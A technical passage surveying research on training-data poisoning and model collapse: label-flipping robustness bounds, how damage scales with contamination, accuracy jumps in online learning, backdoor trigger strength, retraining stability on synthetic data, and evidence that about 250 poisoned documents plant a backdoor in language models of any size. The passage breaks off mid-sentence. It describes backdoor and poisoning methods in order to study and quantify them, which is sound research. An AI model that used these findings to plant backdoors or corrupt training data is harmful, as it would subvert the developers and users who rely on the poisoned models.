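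### Counting the labels that would have to change

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, tried to calculate how much poisoning it takes to change the prediction for an individual test input. They assume the attacker can only change training labels, and define robustness as the smallest number of labels that must change so that some linear classifier fits all the training data and gives the test input the attacker's chosen label. In one case, relabelling two training images was enough for a handwritten 0 to be classified as a 4.

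Finding this number exactly is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large data set. Gupta and colleagues therefore compute lower and upper bounds. For the lower bound, they split the data into small parts, solve each part exactly and add up the answers. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the test input with the desired label, train a classifier and count the original examples it gets wrong.

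On 15 data sets, the average upper bound ranged from about 1% of the training labels, for handwritten digits, to nearly a third, for loan applications. The lower bounds were much weaker, so the true number could be almost anywhere between the two. For census incomes, the average lower bound was 87 labels and the average upper bound was 2,542, out of 80,136. For several data sets, the average lower bound was zero or close to it.

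The definition also makes it hard to tell from this number how many labels an attacker would need to change. The classifier has to fit every label after the changes, so its ordinary mistakes count as changed labels, and a data set that linear models fit badly looks robust just because of those mistakes. Real training tolerates some mistakes, so an attacker may need far fewer changes. On one set of film reviews, Gupta and colleagues' upper bound averaged 1,758 labels. An older method that uses knowledge of the victim's training found sets averaging 67 labels, and retraining with those labels changed produced the attacker's intended answer 61% of the time.

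The number can also be too low, because training may not produce a suitable classifier even if one exists. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels counted in their upper bounds and retrained, the test input got the intended label almost every time on some data sets, but only 17% of the time on the handwritten digits.

### One training rule, the best defence and a proof

A breakdown point or a value of τ describes one training rule. Replacing the mean with the median raises the breakdown point from zero to one half on the same data, so a model may be easy to poison only because its developer chose a fragile method. Kearns and Li's bound and the Lethal Dose Conjecture concern the best defence anyone could build for a task, so they don't guarantee that a model trained in the ordinary way is safe. It may fail at a much smaller dose.

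A certificate is a proof that a particular model or prediction will withstand a given dose of poison. The certified dose can't exceed what the training rule tolerates, but it can be far lower, as the MNIST comparison suggests. Voting defences obtain their certificates by changing how the model is trained. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) describes a way to certify ordinary gradient training instead. The method replaces each weight with a range containing every value that the permitted poison could give it, and updates the ranges as training proceeds. These ranges generally include combinations of weights that no actual poison could produce, so a prediction may be safe even when the ranges are too wide to guarantee it.

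## When damage grows smoothly and when it jumps

A reachability threshold or a breakdown point marks the dose at which some outcome becomes possible. Neither shows how much harm smaller doses do, or whether the harm rises steadily with the dose. Halder and colleagues prove that, under fairly ordinary conditions, a small contamination fraction λ raises a model's loss on clean data roughly in proportion to λ². Their language models didn't follow that rule, so at least one of the conditions must fail in practice.

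### Why damage should grow as λ²

Take a model with one parameter w, and let w₀ be its value after training on clean data. The slope of the clean loss is zero at w₀, and close by it is about h(w − w₀), where h is the curvature of the loss. Let g be the slope of the poison's loss at w₀. Training on the mixture settles where the two slopes cancel. For small λ that means

h(w − w₀) + λg ≈ 0, so w − w₀ ≈ −λg/h.

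The parameter moves in proportion to λ. But w₀ is the bottom of a valley in the clean loss, where small movements cost very little. The added clean loss is about ½h(w − w₀)², which is

λ²g²/(2h).

In the averaging example, with clean values of 1, 2 and 3 and a poisoned value of 10, h is 1 and g is 2 − 10 = −8. So w moves by 8λ and the clean loss rises by 32λ². The clean loss starts at 0.33 and rises by 0.0032 at a contamination fraction of 1% and by four times as much, 0.0128, at 2%.

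With many parameters, g becomes a gradient and h becomes a matrix H of curvatures. If G is the curvature matrix of the evaluation loss, the damage is ½λ² gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g plus terms in λ³ and higher. Halder and colleagues call this result an analyticity barrier. A function is analytic near a point if a power series reproduces it there, and a power series contains only whole-number powers. Damage that grows as λ^1.4, for example, can't come from a model that meets all the conditions.

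### Where the conditions can fail

The argument assumes that the poison stays the same as the dose grows. An attacker who adapts the poison to the dose can do much more damage. If poisoned values in the averaging example have no cap, placing them at 2 + 1/λ moves w from 2 to 3 at any dose, however small. When Lu and colleagues attacked image classifiers, they also searched for new poison at each dose, which may be one reason the first few poisoned images did so much of the damage.

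The clean optimum must also be curved in every direction. Large networks have many directions in which the loss is almost flat, and a weak pull can move the parameters a long way along them. Suppose the clean loss is w⁴, which has no curvature at its minimum, and the poison pulls w upwards with a constant slope of 1. Then w settles near (λ/4)^(1/3), and the damage is about (λ/4)^(4/3). Both losses are analytic, yet the exponent is a fraction. (This example isn't from Halder and colleagues, whose theorem excludes flat minima.)

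A third condition is that the evaluation loss has its minimum at the same parameters as the training loss. If training stops early, or the test data differ from the training data, the gradient of the evaluation loss is not zero at the trained parameters, and the damage starts out proportional to λ. The drop in accuracy also generally starts out proportional to λ, because training minimises a loss and not the error rate.

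Even when every condition holds, the result covers only small doses of poison. Suppose the clean loss is w⁴ − 2w² − w, which has a deep minimum near w = 1.11 and a shallower one near −0.84. The poison's loss is 10w, so training on it lowers w. A developer continues training the clean model on a mixture of clean and poisoned data.

| Contamination fraction | w | Added clean loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.10 | 0.0005 |
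| 10% | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| just above 20.3% | −1.15 | 2.32 |

At about 20.3%, the local minimum holding the model disappears and w jumps to the other one. The damage grows as λ² at first, because everything in this example is analytic and the clean optimum is well curved. A smooth curve measured at low doses is therefore no evidence that higher doses won't cause a jump.

### What happened in language models

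Halder and colleagues pre-trained models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, in the style of OLMo, an openly documented family of language models. The clean data came from C4, a large collection of web text. The poison consisted of short chat exchanges containing a fixed trigger and a reply of either random characters or English text translated into French. They inserted these exchanges at random positions until the poison reached a chosen share of the tokens. They wanted to know how much the poison harmed ordinary text prediction, so they used larger doses than most backdoor studies do. They didn't test whether the trigger worked.

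For both kinds of poison, clean perplexity rose with the dose throughout the tested range. The relative increase roughly followed a power law, Cλ^a, where a was generally not a whole number. The exponent a started near 1 early in training, then fell in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones.

At the end of the planned training, both a and C were higher for larger models. A higher C means more damage at every dose, but a higher a means that damage shrinks faster as the dose does, so whether larger models are more robust can depend on the dose. Training length may also affect the comparison, because the budget listed for the largest model is 39.9 billion tokens, about twice what the stated formula gives, while the other four follow the formula.

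*Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) also fits a smooth law, but uses the share of high-quality data instead of the poisoned share. Its models' loss rose noticeably only after a large drop in quality. One suggested reason is that damaged text still carries useful information. In the translation experiments, a corrupted example lost only half its tokens. The damage was random, so the results are a poor guide to what deliberately chosen poison can do.

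### Heavy tails and fractional exponents

Halder and colleagues explain a fractional exponent using data with heavy tails, in which very large values are rare but not negligible. They describe the tail by an exponent q, where the chance that a value exceeds t is t^(−q). If q = 2, one value in 100 exceeds 10 and one in 10,000 exceeds 100.

A developer who wants to estimate the mean of such data can limit the influence of poison by clipping every value to the range from −K to K. (Halder and colleagues write τ for this clipping level.) Clipping also discards genuine information. With q = 2 the true mean is 2, and clipping lowers the estimate by 1/K. An attacker who puts a fraction λ of the data at −K lowers it by roughly a further λK. The total error is about

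1/K + λK,

which is smallest when K = 1/√λ. At λ = 1%, the best K is 10 and the error is about 0.2. At λ = 0.01%, the best K is 100 and the error is about 0.02. The damage is proportional to the squared error, so it falls a hundredfold when the dose does. Under the λ² rule it would have fallen ten-thousandfold.

The paper's full model is a regression with P parameters and D examples, in which each example carries information about only one parameter. The exponent depends on how many examples each parameter gets.

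Suppose there are 1,000 parameters and 2,000 examples, so each parameter gets about two examples. If 1% of the examples are poisoned, those 20 examples affect only about 20 parameters. Each affected parameter has almost no clean data to outweigh the poison, so it moves by an amount proportional to K. The damage is the number of affected parameters times the squared movement, which is proportional to λK². Clipping adds an error proportional to K^(−q), and choosing K to minimize the total gives damage proportional to λ^(q/(q+2)).

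With 10 million examples, each parameter gets about 10,000 examples, of which 100 are poisoned. Poison now reaches every parameter, but the clean data dilute its effect to λK. The damage is the square of the sum of two terms, one proportional to K^(−(q−1)) and the other to λK. At the K that minimizes the damage, it is proportional to λ^(2−2/q).

| Tail exponent q | Few examples per parameter | Value at λ = 0.01 | Ample examples | Value at λ = 0.01 |
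|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | λ^0.43 | 0.14 | λ^0.67 | 0.046 |
| 2 | λ^0.5 | 0.1 | λ | 0.01 |
| 4 | λ^0.67 | 0.046 | λ^1.5 | 0.001 |

For q = 2, a developer who cuts the dose λ to a hundredth of its value reduces the damage tenfold when each parameter has few examples and a hundredfold when examples are ample. For very heavy tails, with q below about 1.24, damage instead falls faster when examples are few. Each law has its own constant in front, so the factors of 0.1 and 0.01 for q = 2 don't mean that damage is ten times as high when examples are few.

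The two limits don't commute, so the exponent depends on whether λ shrinks at a fixed ratio of parameters to data or the data becomes ample first. In simulations with q = 2, the fitted exponent moved from 1 to 0.5 as the number of parameters per example rose. If language models behave similarly, a law fitted at high doses may predict too little damage at very low doses.

All these laws are continuous, including those with exponents below 1, which are extremely steep near zero. They assume that the developer knows the dose and sets K to match. If K is fixed and the damage is measured against a clean model clipped the same way, the damage is proportional to λ when λ is small. The fractional power comes from changing the training rule at each dose.

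### Which steps are hypotheses for language models

Pre-training doesn't normally include a clipping level that depends on the amount of poison, but Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time has a similar effect. In a direction with curvature h, training for a time T covers a fraction 1 − e^(−hT) of the distance to the minimum. With T = 5, that fraction is 99% if h is 1, but only 5% if h is 0.01. Stopping at T therefore prevents most of the learning in the flattest directions, including much of the poison's effect there.

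This filter follows mathematically once the loss is approximated by a quadratic around a late checkpoint. Getting from there to the power law takes several more assumptions:

- The inverse of the curvature has a heavy tail. Halder and colleagues found signs of this in one model with 168 million parameters, although their estimates were unreliable over part of the range.
- As training continues, the remaining clean error shrinks as a power of time, and the poison's influence grows as a smaller power.
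- Training happens to last about as long as it takes for these two effects to balance.

They present the result as a plausible mechanism, not an established one. The last assumption is the hardest to reconcile with their experiments. The balancing time depends on λ, so the fractional exponent appears when training gets longer as the dose gets smaller. But the experiments compared doses at the same training time, where their formula reduces to one term proportional to λ and another proportional to λ².

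Such a sum can look like a fractional power. For example, λ + 20λ² is 0.012 at a contamination fraction of 1% and 0.3 at 10%. A 25-fold increase in damage from a tenfold increase in contamination suggests an exponent of about 1.4. If both terms are positive, the apparent exponent always lies between 1 and 2. The larger models' exponents could therefore come from an ordinary smooth curve without a heavy tail. The smaller models' exponents, which fell below 1, need some other explanation. Measurements over a much wider range of doses would help distinguish the sum from a power law, because only a power law stays straight on a log-log plot.

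### A discontinuity in accuracy

*Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) proves that accuracy can be discontinuous. It studies a model that keeps learning from a stream of new examples while an attacker alters the labels. The attacker moves each label a fraction a of the way from its correct value to the value the attacker's target model would give.

The attacker wants the learner close to the target but also wants to keep the alterations small. A number C sets the price of altering labels, and the attack's strength is 1/C. For a linear model that learns from very large batches, the learner ends up the same fraction a of the way to the target. The best choice for the attacker minimises

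(1 − a)² + Ca²,

which gives a = 1/(1 + C).

Now let the target be the exact opposite of the correct model, so that it gets every example wrong. The learner's weights settle at (C − 1)/(C + 1) times the correct weights. At C = 1.1 that multiple is 0.048, and the learner still classifies everything correctly because only the sign of its score matters. At C = 0.9 the multiple is −0.053, and it gets everything wrong. Accuracy drops from 100% to 0% as C passes 1. (The printed formula for accuracy has the two sides the wrong way round, but the formula for the weights is clear.)

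The weights pass smoothly through zero as C passes 1, and the squared error, which is proportional to a², doesn't jump there either. Accuracy jumps because it depends only on the sign, much as pass marks make gradual improvement look sudden. The jump still matters to anyone who uses the classifier's answers, but a developer who tracked the loss would see it rise steadily well before accuracy collapsed.

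Here the strength of the attack varies, while the contamination fraction stays at 100% because the attacker alters every label. Margiotta and colleagues also consider an attacker who can alter only a fraction of each batch, which this report calls λ. For large batches, the learner then moves 1/(1 + C/λ) of the way to the target. It reaches the halfway point, where accuracy collapses, when λ equals C. So if C is fixed at 0.25, accuracy also drops abruptly as λ passes 25%.

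To cancel the other 75% of the data, that attack needs altered labels that are three times as large as the correct ones and have the opposite sign. If the attacker can't use labels larger than the target's own, a can't exceed 1 and the jump requires contaminating at least 50% of the data.

### Small batches and real images

With finite batches, the learner's weights fluctuate from step to step. Near the critical strength, these fluctuations move the learner back and forth across zero, so its average accuracy falls smoothly. The drop steepens as batches grow and becomes a jump only in the limit of infinite batch size, as with phase transitions in physics.

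Small batches also help the attacker. Margiotta and colleagues analyse a "greedy" attacker, who looks only one training step ahead. For batches of P examples with normally distributed inputs, the average weights reach the halfway point at C = (P + 2)/P.

| Examples per batch | C at the halfway point | Attack strength needed, 1/C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
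| no limit | 1 | 1 |

In a batch of one, the attacker can fit the alteration to that example, but in a larger batch the attacker must use a single value of a for every example. If the attacker can choose a separate alteration for each label, batch size no longer matters and the halfway point is always at C = 3. In simulations, the greedy attack did almost as well as one with access to the whole future stream.

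Margiotta and colleagues then tried greedy attacks on real images. They trained logistic regression and a small convolutional network to tell the handwritten digits 1 and 7 apart. They also retrained the last layer of two larger networks already trained on photographs, VGG11 and ResNet-18, to distinguish cats from dogs. In all four models, accuracy collapsed over a narrow range of attack strengths, while the distance from the correct model changed gradually, much as in the linear theory.

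The results for the small convolutional network come from single runs, and the set-up favours the attacker. The attacker sees the learner's current state and can alter every label, the learner has no defence, and training continues until the learner's behaviour settles.

### When more poison weakens a backdoor

Unlike in the cases so far, more poison need not mean more damage with a backdoor, as Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) show in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. They analyse linear classifiers trained on two bell-shaped clusters of data, with the number of input dimensions and the number of examples growing together. The attacker takes a fraction λ of the training set, all from the minus class, adds a trigger of strength α to each example and relabels it plus.

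Two quantities describe the trained model. Its trigger alignment is how strongly its weights respond to the trigger, and its clean alignment is how strongly they respond to the real difference between the classes. For squared loss, and a trigger unrelated to that difference, Flynn and colleagues derive formulas for both. Setting the constants that describe the data to 1 gives a trigger alignment of

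λ(3 − 2λ)α / (2 + λ(2 − λ)α²).

The table compares a weak training trigger (α = 1) with a strong one (α = 10).

| Contamination fraction | Trigger alignment, weak | Clean alignment, weak | Trigger alignment, strong | Clean alignment, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.490 | 0.075 | 0.494 |
| 5% | 0.069 | 0.452 | 0.123 | 0.481 |
| 20% | 0.220 | 0.322 | 0.137 | 0.437 |
| 40% | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.133 | 0.367 |

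With the weak trigger, more poison always strengthens the planted association over this range. With the strong trigger, the association peaks at a contamination fraction of about 21% and then weakens slightly. Clean alignment falls as contamination increases in both cases.

A poisoned example still has the features of the minus class, so the model fits its label only if the response to the trigger outweighs the response to those features. As the poison increases, the model responds less to the real features, so less weight on the trigger is enough to fit the poisoned labels. A strong trigger makes those labels easy to fit anyway, so beyond a certain dose this effect dominates and causes the decline.

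The decline is also small. The general formula implies that, whatever the constants, trigger alignment falls by at most about 11% between its peak and a contamination fraction of 50%. This decline doesn't necessarily make the attack less successful, because a triggered input fools the model when the response to the trigger exceeds the response to the real features, and the response to the real features is falling too.

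Trigger strength has a larger effect. At a contamination fraction of 5%, trigger alignment in the example rises from 0.069 at α = 1 to 0.164 at α = 4.5, then falls to 0.123 at α = 10. Flynn and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs and held the test trigger constant. As the training trigger got stronger, the attack's success also rose and then fell, while clean accuracy kept improving. Those runs all used a 5% dose, so they don't show whether a larger dose can weaken the association. The evidence that it can comes from the squared-loss theory and matching simulations, and may not carry over to deep networks.

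A fixed poisoning recipe can become less effective as the dose rises, even though, as shown earlier, any parameters reachable at one dose remain reachable at every larger dose. The earlier result assumes that the attacker can fill any part of their share they don't want to poison with copies of clean data, whereas Flynn and colleagues' attacker puts the trigger into the whole share. In the strong-trigger example, an attacker who controls 40% of the data could add the trigger to only 21% and leave the rest clean, which would restore the peak alignment of 0.137.

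## Stability of models retrained on synthetic data

Training data can also deteriorate without an attacker. Developers who collect web pages for their next model also collect text and images that earlier models generated, which researchers call synthetic data. The new model's output may in turn enter the training data for the next. Training on synthetic data can make a model less accurate or its output less varied, an effect known as model collapse.

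In this section, the ratio ε and the share λ refer to synthetic examples instead of poisoned ones. An attacker's poison usually stays the same throughout training, but synthetic data changes whenever the model does, so small errors may shrink or build up between rounds. Retraining is stable if a model that starts slightly off the best available fit to the real data returns to it over repeated rounds, which makes that fit a stable fixed point.

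### A bell curve retrained on its own samples

Suppose the real data follow a bell curve (a Gaussian) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model is a bell curve whose mean starts at 0.8. In each round, the developer mixes equal numbers of real and synthetic values, so ε is 1 and λ is 50%, and fits a new curve to the mix. With very large samples, the mean falls to 0.4 after the first round, then to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Each round multiplies the error in the mean by λ, so retraining is stable for any synthetic share below 100%, although at 99% the error takes 69 rounds to halve.

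With 100% synthetic data, the mean stays at 0.8 because no real data pulls it back. Small samples make matters worse, since every fit gets the standard deviation slightly wrong and these errors multiply. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* that the average standard deviation then shrinks by a constant factor per round, so the model eventually generates almost the same value every time. With 10 values per round, the factor is about 0.973, which leaves an average standard deviation of 0.06 after 100 rounds. With 100 values per round, the average is still 0.78 by then.

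Real data also limits these sampling errors. At λ = 50%, each round adds a new error to the mean but halves the old ones. If the real data is fresh each round, the variance of the total error settles at about 4/3 of what a single round adds. Synthetic data can also reduce the error, because the previous model carries information from real samples that the developer no longer has. *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the error in an estimated mean is lowest when real data gets about 62% of the weight (the reciprocal of the golden ratio) rather than 100%.

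### The stability theorem

Bertrand and colleagues prove a similar result for a broad class of generative models. Let θ* be the parameters that fit the real distribution best. Retraining maximises the log-likelihood of the real data plus ε times that of the synthetic data. When the model at θ* generates the synthetic data, θ* maximises the first term by definition and the second because no parameters fit a model's samples better than the ones that produced them. Retraining therefore leaves the model at θ* for any ε, which makes θ* a fixed point.

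To show that nearby models return to θ*, they make three assumptions:

- The log-likelihood of the real data curves downwards at θ* by at least α in every direction.
- The curvature that one data point contributes changes by at most L per unit of distance between data points.
- The best model lies at a distance d from the real distribution, and Ld is less than α. (This is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.)

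Retraining is then stable if

ε(1 + Ld/α) < 1/2.

In the paper, this ratio is λ and the distance d is ε. If the best model fits perfectly, d is 0 and the ratio must stay below 0.5, or one synthetic example for every two real ones, so synthetic examples can make up just under a third of the total. If Ld/α is 0.25, the ratio must stay below 0.4.

A small ratio works because the real data pulls the next model towards θ* while the synthetic data pulls it towards the current model. With one parameter, let a be the strength of the real data's curvature and b that of the synthetic data's. The part of an error that survives a round is

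εb / (a + εb).

The smaller ε is, the less survives. The quantities L and d matter because they limit how far b can exceed a.

This fraction is below 1 for every finite ratio, so the theorem is very conservative. With a perfect fit and ε = 0.25, it guarantees that at most a third of the error survives each round, but only a fifth does. At ε = 1 it guarantees nothing, although the error halves each round. Bertrand and colleagues leave open whether their condition is necessary. Their formula for many parameters suggests that it isn't, because each independent component of a small error shrinks by a fraction of the same form. They don't draw this conclusion themselves, and it holds only near θ* and with unlimited data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) relaxes the condition to ε < α/(2Ld), which allows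 up to two synthetic examples per real one when Ld/α is 0.25. The original limit of one half therefore comes from the method of proof and doesn't mark a real transition.

Bertrand and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. One model stayed stable on CIFAR-10 photographs at every ratio they tried from 0 to 1. On photographs of faces, the same type of model was stable at ratios below 0.5, but at a ratio of 1 its images could drift further from the real ones with each round. Training only on synthetic images failed every time. The limit for faces matches the number in the theorem, but given the CIFAR-10 result, that may well be a coincidence.

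The theorem also assumes that a model's samples represent it accurately. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) identifies four sources of error in training and sampling, and shows that one of them, truncation, alone is enough to make the models drift from the real distribution.

Human selection also moves the fixed point. Suppose a model draws cats and dogs equally often, and people who see two of its pictures post a cat whenever there is one. Cats then make up 75% of the posted pictures, and if the next model is trained only on those, cats make up 94% of the next round's posts. Ferbach and colleagues prove that this process converges on whatever people like best and loses all other variety. If half of each training set is real and evenly split, the share of cats in the model's output settles at about 71%. Real data limits the drift, but the model no longer returns to the true distribution.

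### When more data stops helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They show that even one synthetic example in 1,000 can stop larger training sets from improving a model. Their simplest case is a linear regression with d inputs and n examples, in which a share λ of the examples gets its labels from a wrong rule. Let σ² be the noise in the labels and c² the average squared difference between the wrong rule's answers and the right ones. When n is much larger than d, the test error is about

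σ²d/n + λ²c².

Adding data at the same synthetic share shrinks the first term but not the second. The table uses σ² = c² = 1 and d = 100.

| Synthetic share λ | Error that more data can't remove | Examples needed before the two terms are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 100 million |

Strong model collapse means that the error levels off above zero at any fixed synthetic share. This floor depends smoothly on the share, through the same λ² that Halder and colleagues derived for small doses of poison. At a share of 0.1%, a developer with fewer than several million examples would hardly notice the floor. Giving the synthetic examples less weight lowers it, but only a weight of zero removes it.

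This is compatible with the stability theorem because the two results cover different situations. Dohmatob and colleagues' main result concerns what happens as the dataset grows while the wrong rule never improves. Bertrand and colleagues ask whether repeated rounds of training lead back to the best fit. In their setup, the developer replaces the synthetic data after every round with output from the latest model, so the source improves along with the model.

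Dohmatob and colleagues also analyse repeated replacement. Each round's error is about λ² times the previous round's error, plus σ²d/n. If λ is 50%, σ²d/n is 0.01 and the first synthetic source has an error of 1, the errors in the next three rounds are 0.26, 0.075 and 0.029, and they eventually level off at 0.013. That final level is 4/3 of σ²d/n, so more data reduces it. But the method needs plenty of real data in every round. In simulations with equal parts real and synthetic data, five rounds gave worse results than training on the real half alone. When there is hardly any real data, the error grows with each round.

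The evidence from language models is less clear-cut. Dohmatob and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on children's stories and found that adding synthetic stories slowed the improvement from more data. They expected the improvement to stop eventually, but these runs show only the slowdown. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a much larger study, found that one round of training on natural text mixed with model-rephrased text did not make models worse. Textbook-style synthetic text often did, even when most of the mixture was natural. Rephrased text presumably stays closer to the original, which corresponds to a smaller c².

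### Keeping the old data

A developer may also keep all the data from earlier rounds and add to it. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulating data can have very different results from replacing it. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) analyses accumulation when a share λ of each new batch is synthetic and the developer can't tell which examples those are.

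Amin and colleagues first consider a developer who estimates a mean by averaging all the data collected so far. After t rounds, the variance of the error is proportional to 1/t if λ is below 50%, and to 1/t^(2(1−λ)) if λ is above 50%. Halving the variance takes twice as many rounds when λ is 25%, four times as many at 75% and 32 times as many at 90%. At 100%, the variance rises to 1.64 times its first-round value, so the developer would do better to keep the first batch and ignore the rest. Only the rate of improvement changes at 50%, where it starts to fall gradually, although Amin and colleagues call this a phase change.

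Classification can fail outright under the ordinary method, which picks the rule that makes the fewest errors on the data so far. Suppose the first batch lacks some rare input, and the model guesses its label wrong. Each time the input appears later, it has the model's wrong label with probability λ and the right one otherwise. The error persists as long as the wrong labels outnumber the right ones.

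At λ = 50% or less, the number of right labels is certain to catch up with the number of wrong ones eventually. Above 50%, it may never do so. The chance that wrong labels outnumber right ones from the input's first appearance onward is 2λ − 1, which is 20% at λ = 60% and 50% at λ = 75%. Permanent failure thus has a sharp threshold at 50%, but its probability rises continuously from zero above that point. The damage can also be small because the input is so rare. With batches of 100 and λ = 75%, the theorem guarantees an average error of only about 0.06%.

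Other algorithms avoid the problem at any share of synthetic data below 100%. In one of them, the developer occasionally releases a model that guesses at random. The synthetic labels in the next batch are then right half the time, so even at λ = 90% about 55% of the batch's labels are right, and the majority label is reliable given enough such batches. The drawback is that the developer must sometimes release a useless model.

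The other algorithm uses the developer's knowledge of the previous model. Any label that differs from that model's answer must be real, so the disagreements show where the model is wrong. The error falls roughly as 1/√t, compared with 1/t^(1/4) for the first method. Kearns and Li's limit on malicious contamination doesn't apply, because here the false labels come from a source the developer knows. Web data is harder to handle this way because it contains the output of many models as well as human labeling mistakes, so a disagreement would no longer prove that the model was wrong. Amin and colleagues assume that real labels are always correct and that the developer knows λ, and they ignore how much computation is needed.

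### Synthetic shares in language models

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on encyclopaedia text for about 15 generations. In each generation, the latest model wrote 25%, 50% or 100% of the training text. The model began to give fluent but wrong answers to exam questions only in later generations with 25% synthetic text, around the middle of the run with 50%, and early with 100%. With 100%, it went on to produce gibberish.

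These transitions occur over generations of retraining, and the experiment doesn't identify a critical share of synthetic data. Accuracy declined at all three shares tested, and the timing also depended on how the questions were asked. At 50%, accuracy collapsed by generation 6 when the prompt included worked examples, but held until about generation 8 with short-answer prompts. The experiment didn't test a 0% share, so part of the decline may come from repeated fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text, whether human-written or synthetic. This may also be why accuracy fell at 25%, a synthetic-to-real ratio of one third, which is within the stability theorem's limit for a well-fitted model. The theorem concerns whether retraining returns to the model that best fits the training text, and that model may still do badly on exams.

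In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues found that accuracy dropped consistently when they continued pre-training on mostly synthetic data over several rounds. Realistic filtering of the data reduced the drop but didn't eliminate it.

In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) varied the share of synthetic data in smaller steps, using Pythia language models. The table shows how many points the 6.9-billion-parameter model lost after one round of training with unfiltered synthetic data.

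| Task | Score with no synthetic data | Points lost at 10% synthetic | At 20% | At 30% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 58.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 4.1 | 9.2 |
| Maths | 24.1 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 9.9 |
| Factual questions | 36.7 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 9.9 |
| Reading | 68.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 7.9 |
| Code | 18.9 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 8.5 |

Scores fall faster above a 20% share, and on four of the five tasks they fall most steeply between 20% and 30%, then slightly more slowly. Du and colleagues instead report that the decline speeds up beyond 30%. They also describe shares up to 20% as safe, although at 20% maths and code had already lost 5% and 7% of their baseline scores.

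The maths results need particular caution. A loss of 4.8 points at 30% means a score of 19.3, but another table in the same paper gives 23.8 for what appears to be the same model, task and share. If 23.8 is right, the maths score barely fell at 30%. Du and colleagues also report that a model's confidence becomes less reliable before its accuracy falls. This would be a useful early warning, but their main example depends on the 23.8 score.

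The effect of model size depends on how the loss is measured. At 30% synthetic data, the smallest model lost 38% of its baseline maths score and the largest lost 16%. But in percentage points, the largest model lost more, 4.5 compared with 3.1. In all these runs, synthetic examples replaced real ones, so part of each loss may come from having less real data.

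## Whether a count or a share of poisoned data matters

The harm from synthetic data depends on its share of the training set, and so does the harm from poison that makes a model worse in general. Backdoors in language models seem to depend instead on the number of poisoned documents. In the largest pre-training experiments so far, about the same number planted a backdoor whether a model trained on 6 billion tokens or 260 billion.

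Whether an attacker needs a fixed count or a fixed share of poisoned data matters because developers train larger models on more data. An attacker who needs 0.1% of the tokens has to write more text for each new generation of models, while one who needs 250 documents doesn't. Yet experiments on how language models memorise facts have found a sharp threshold in the share of the data, below which models memorise almost nothing even after hundreds of repetitions.

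### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal because it makes good use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and they trained every version with three random seeds.

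The poisoned documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of each model's text with and without the trigger, and counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed at every size.

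The table converts these counts into shares of the training tokens, using the average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

| Model | Training tokens | 100 documents (failed) | 250 documents (worked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million, half the data | 6 billion | 0.0028% | 0.0070% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0014% | 0.0035% |
| 600 million, double the data | 24 billion | 0.0007% | 0.0018% |
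| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00006% | 0.00016% |

No single share of poisoned data separates the failures from the successes. In the 600-million-parameter model, a share of 0.0028% failed with half the training data, while a smaller share of 0.0018% worked with double the training data. Larger models learning faster can't explain this result, because the model size was the same in both cases.

The threshold is known less precisely than "near-constant" may suggest. It lies between 100 and 250 documents at each size, so it could differ between sizes by a factor of up to 2.5 without the experiments detecting it. Testing only three counts also can't show whether success rises steeply or gradually between them.

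Souly and colleagues tested a second behaviour, switching from English to German, by resuming the training of Pythia, a published 6.9-billion-parameter model, from a halfway checkpoint. They varied the poisoned share of the training data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack had similar success rates in models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples, although models with a lower poisoned share had seen far more clean text.

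As an exception, the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the behaviour when poison made up a large part of a batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model may need a certain number of successive training steps that include poison, so packing many examples into one step wastes some of them. They also tested batches made up entirely of poison. Four training steps on these batches, with about 4,000 examples in total, were enough whether the model had previously trained on 35,000 or 142,000 clean batches.

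### Fine-tuning and fading

The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They then searched for a simple formula to fit the results. For k poisoned examples in a data set of n, the success rate was roughly

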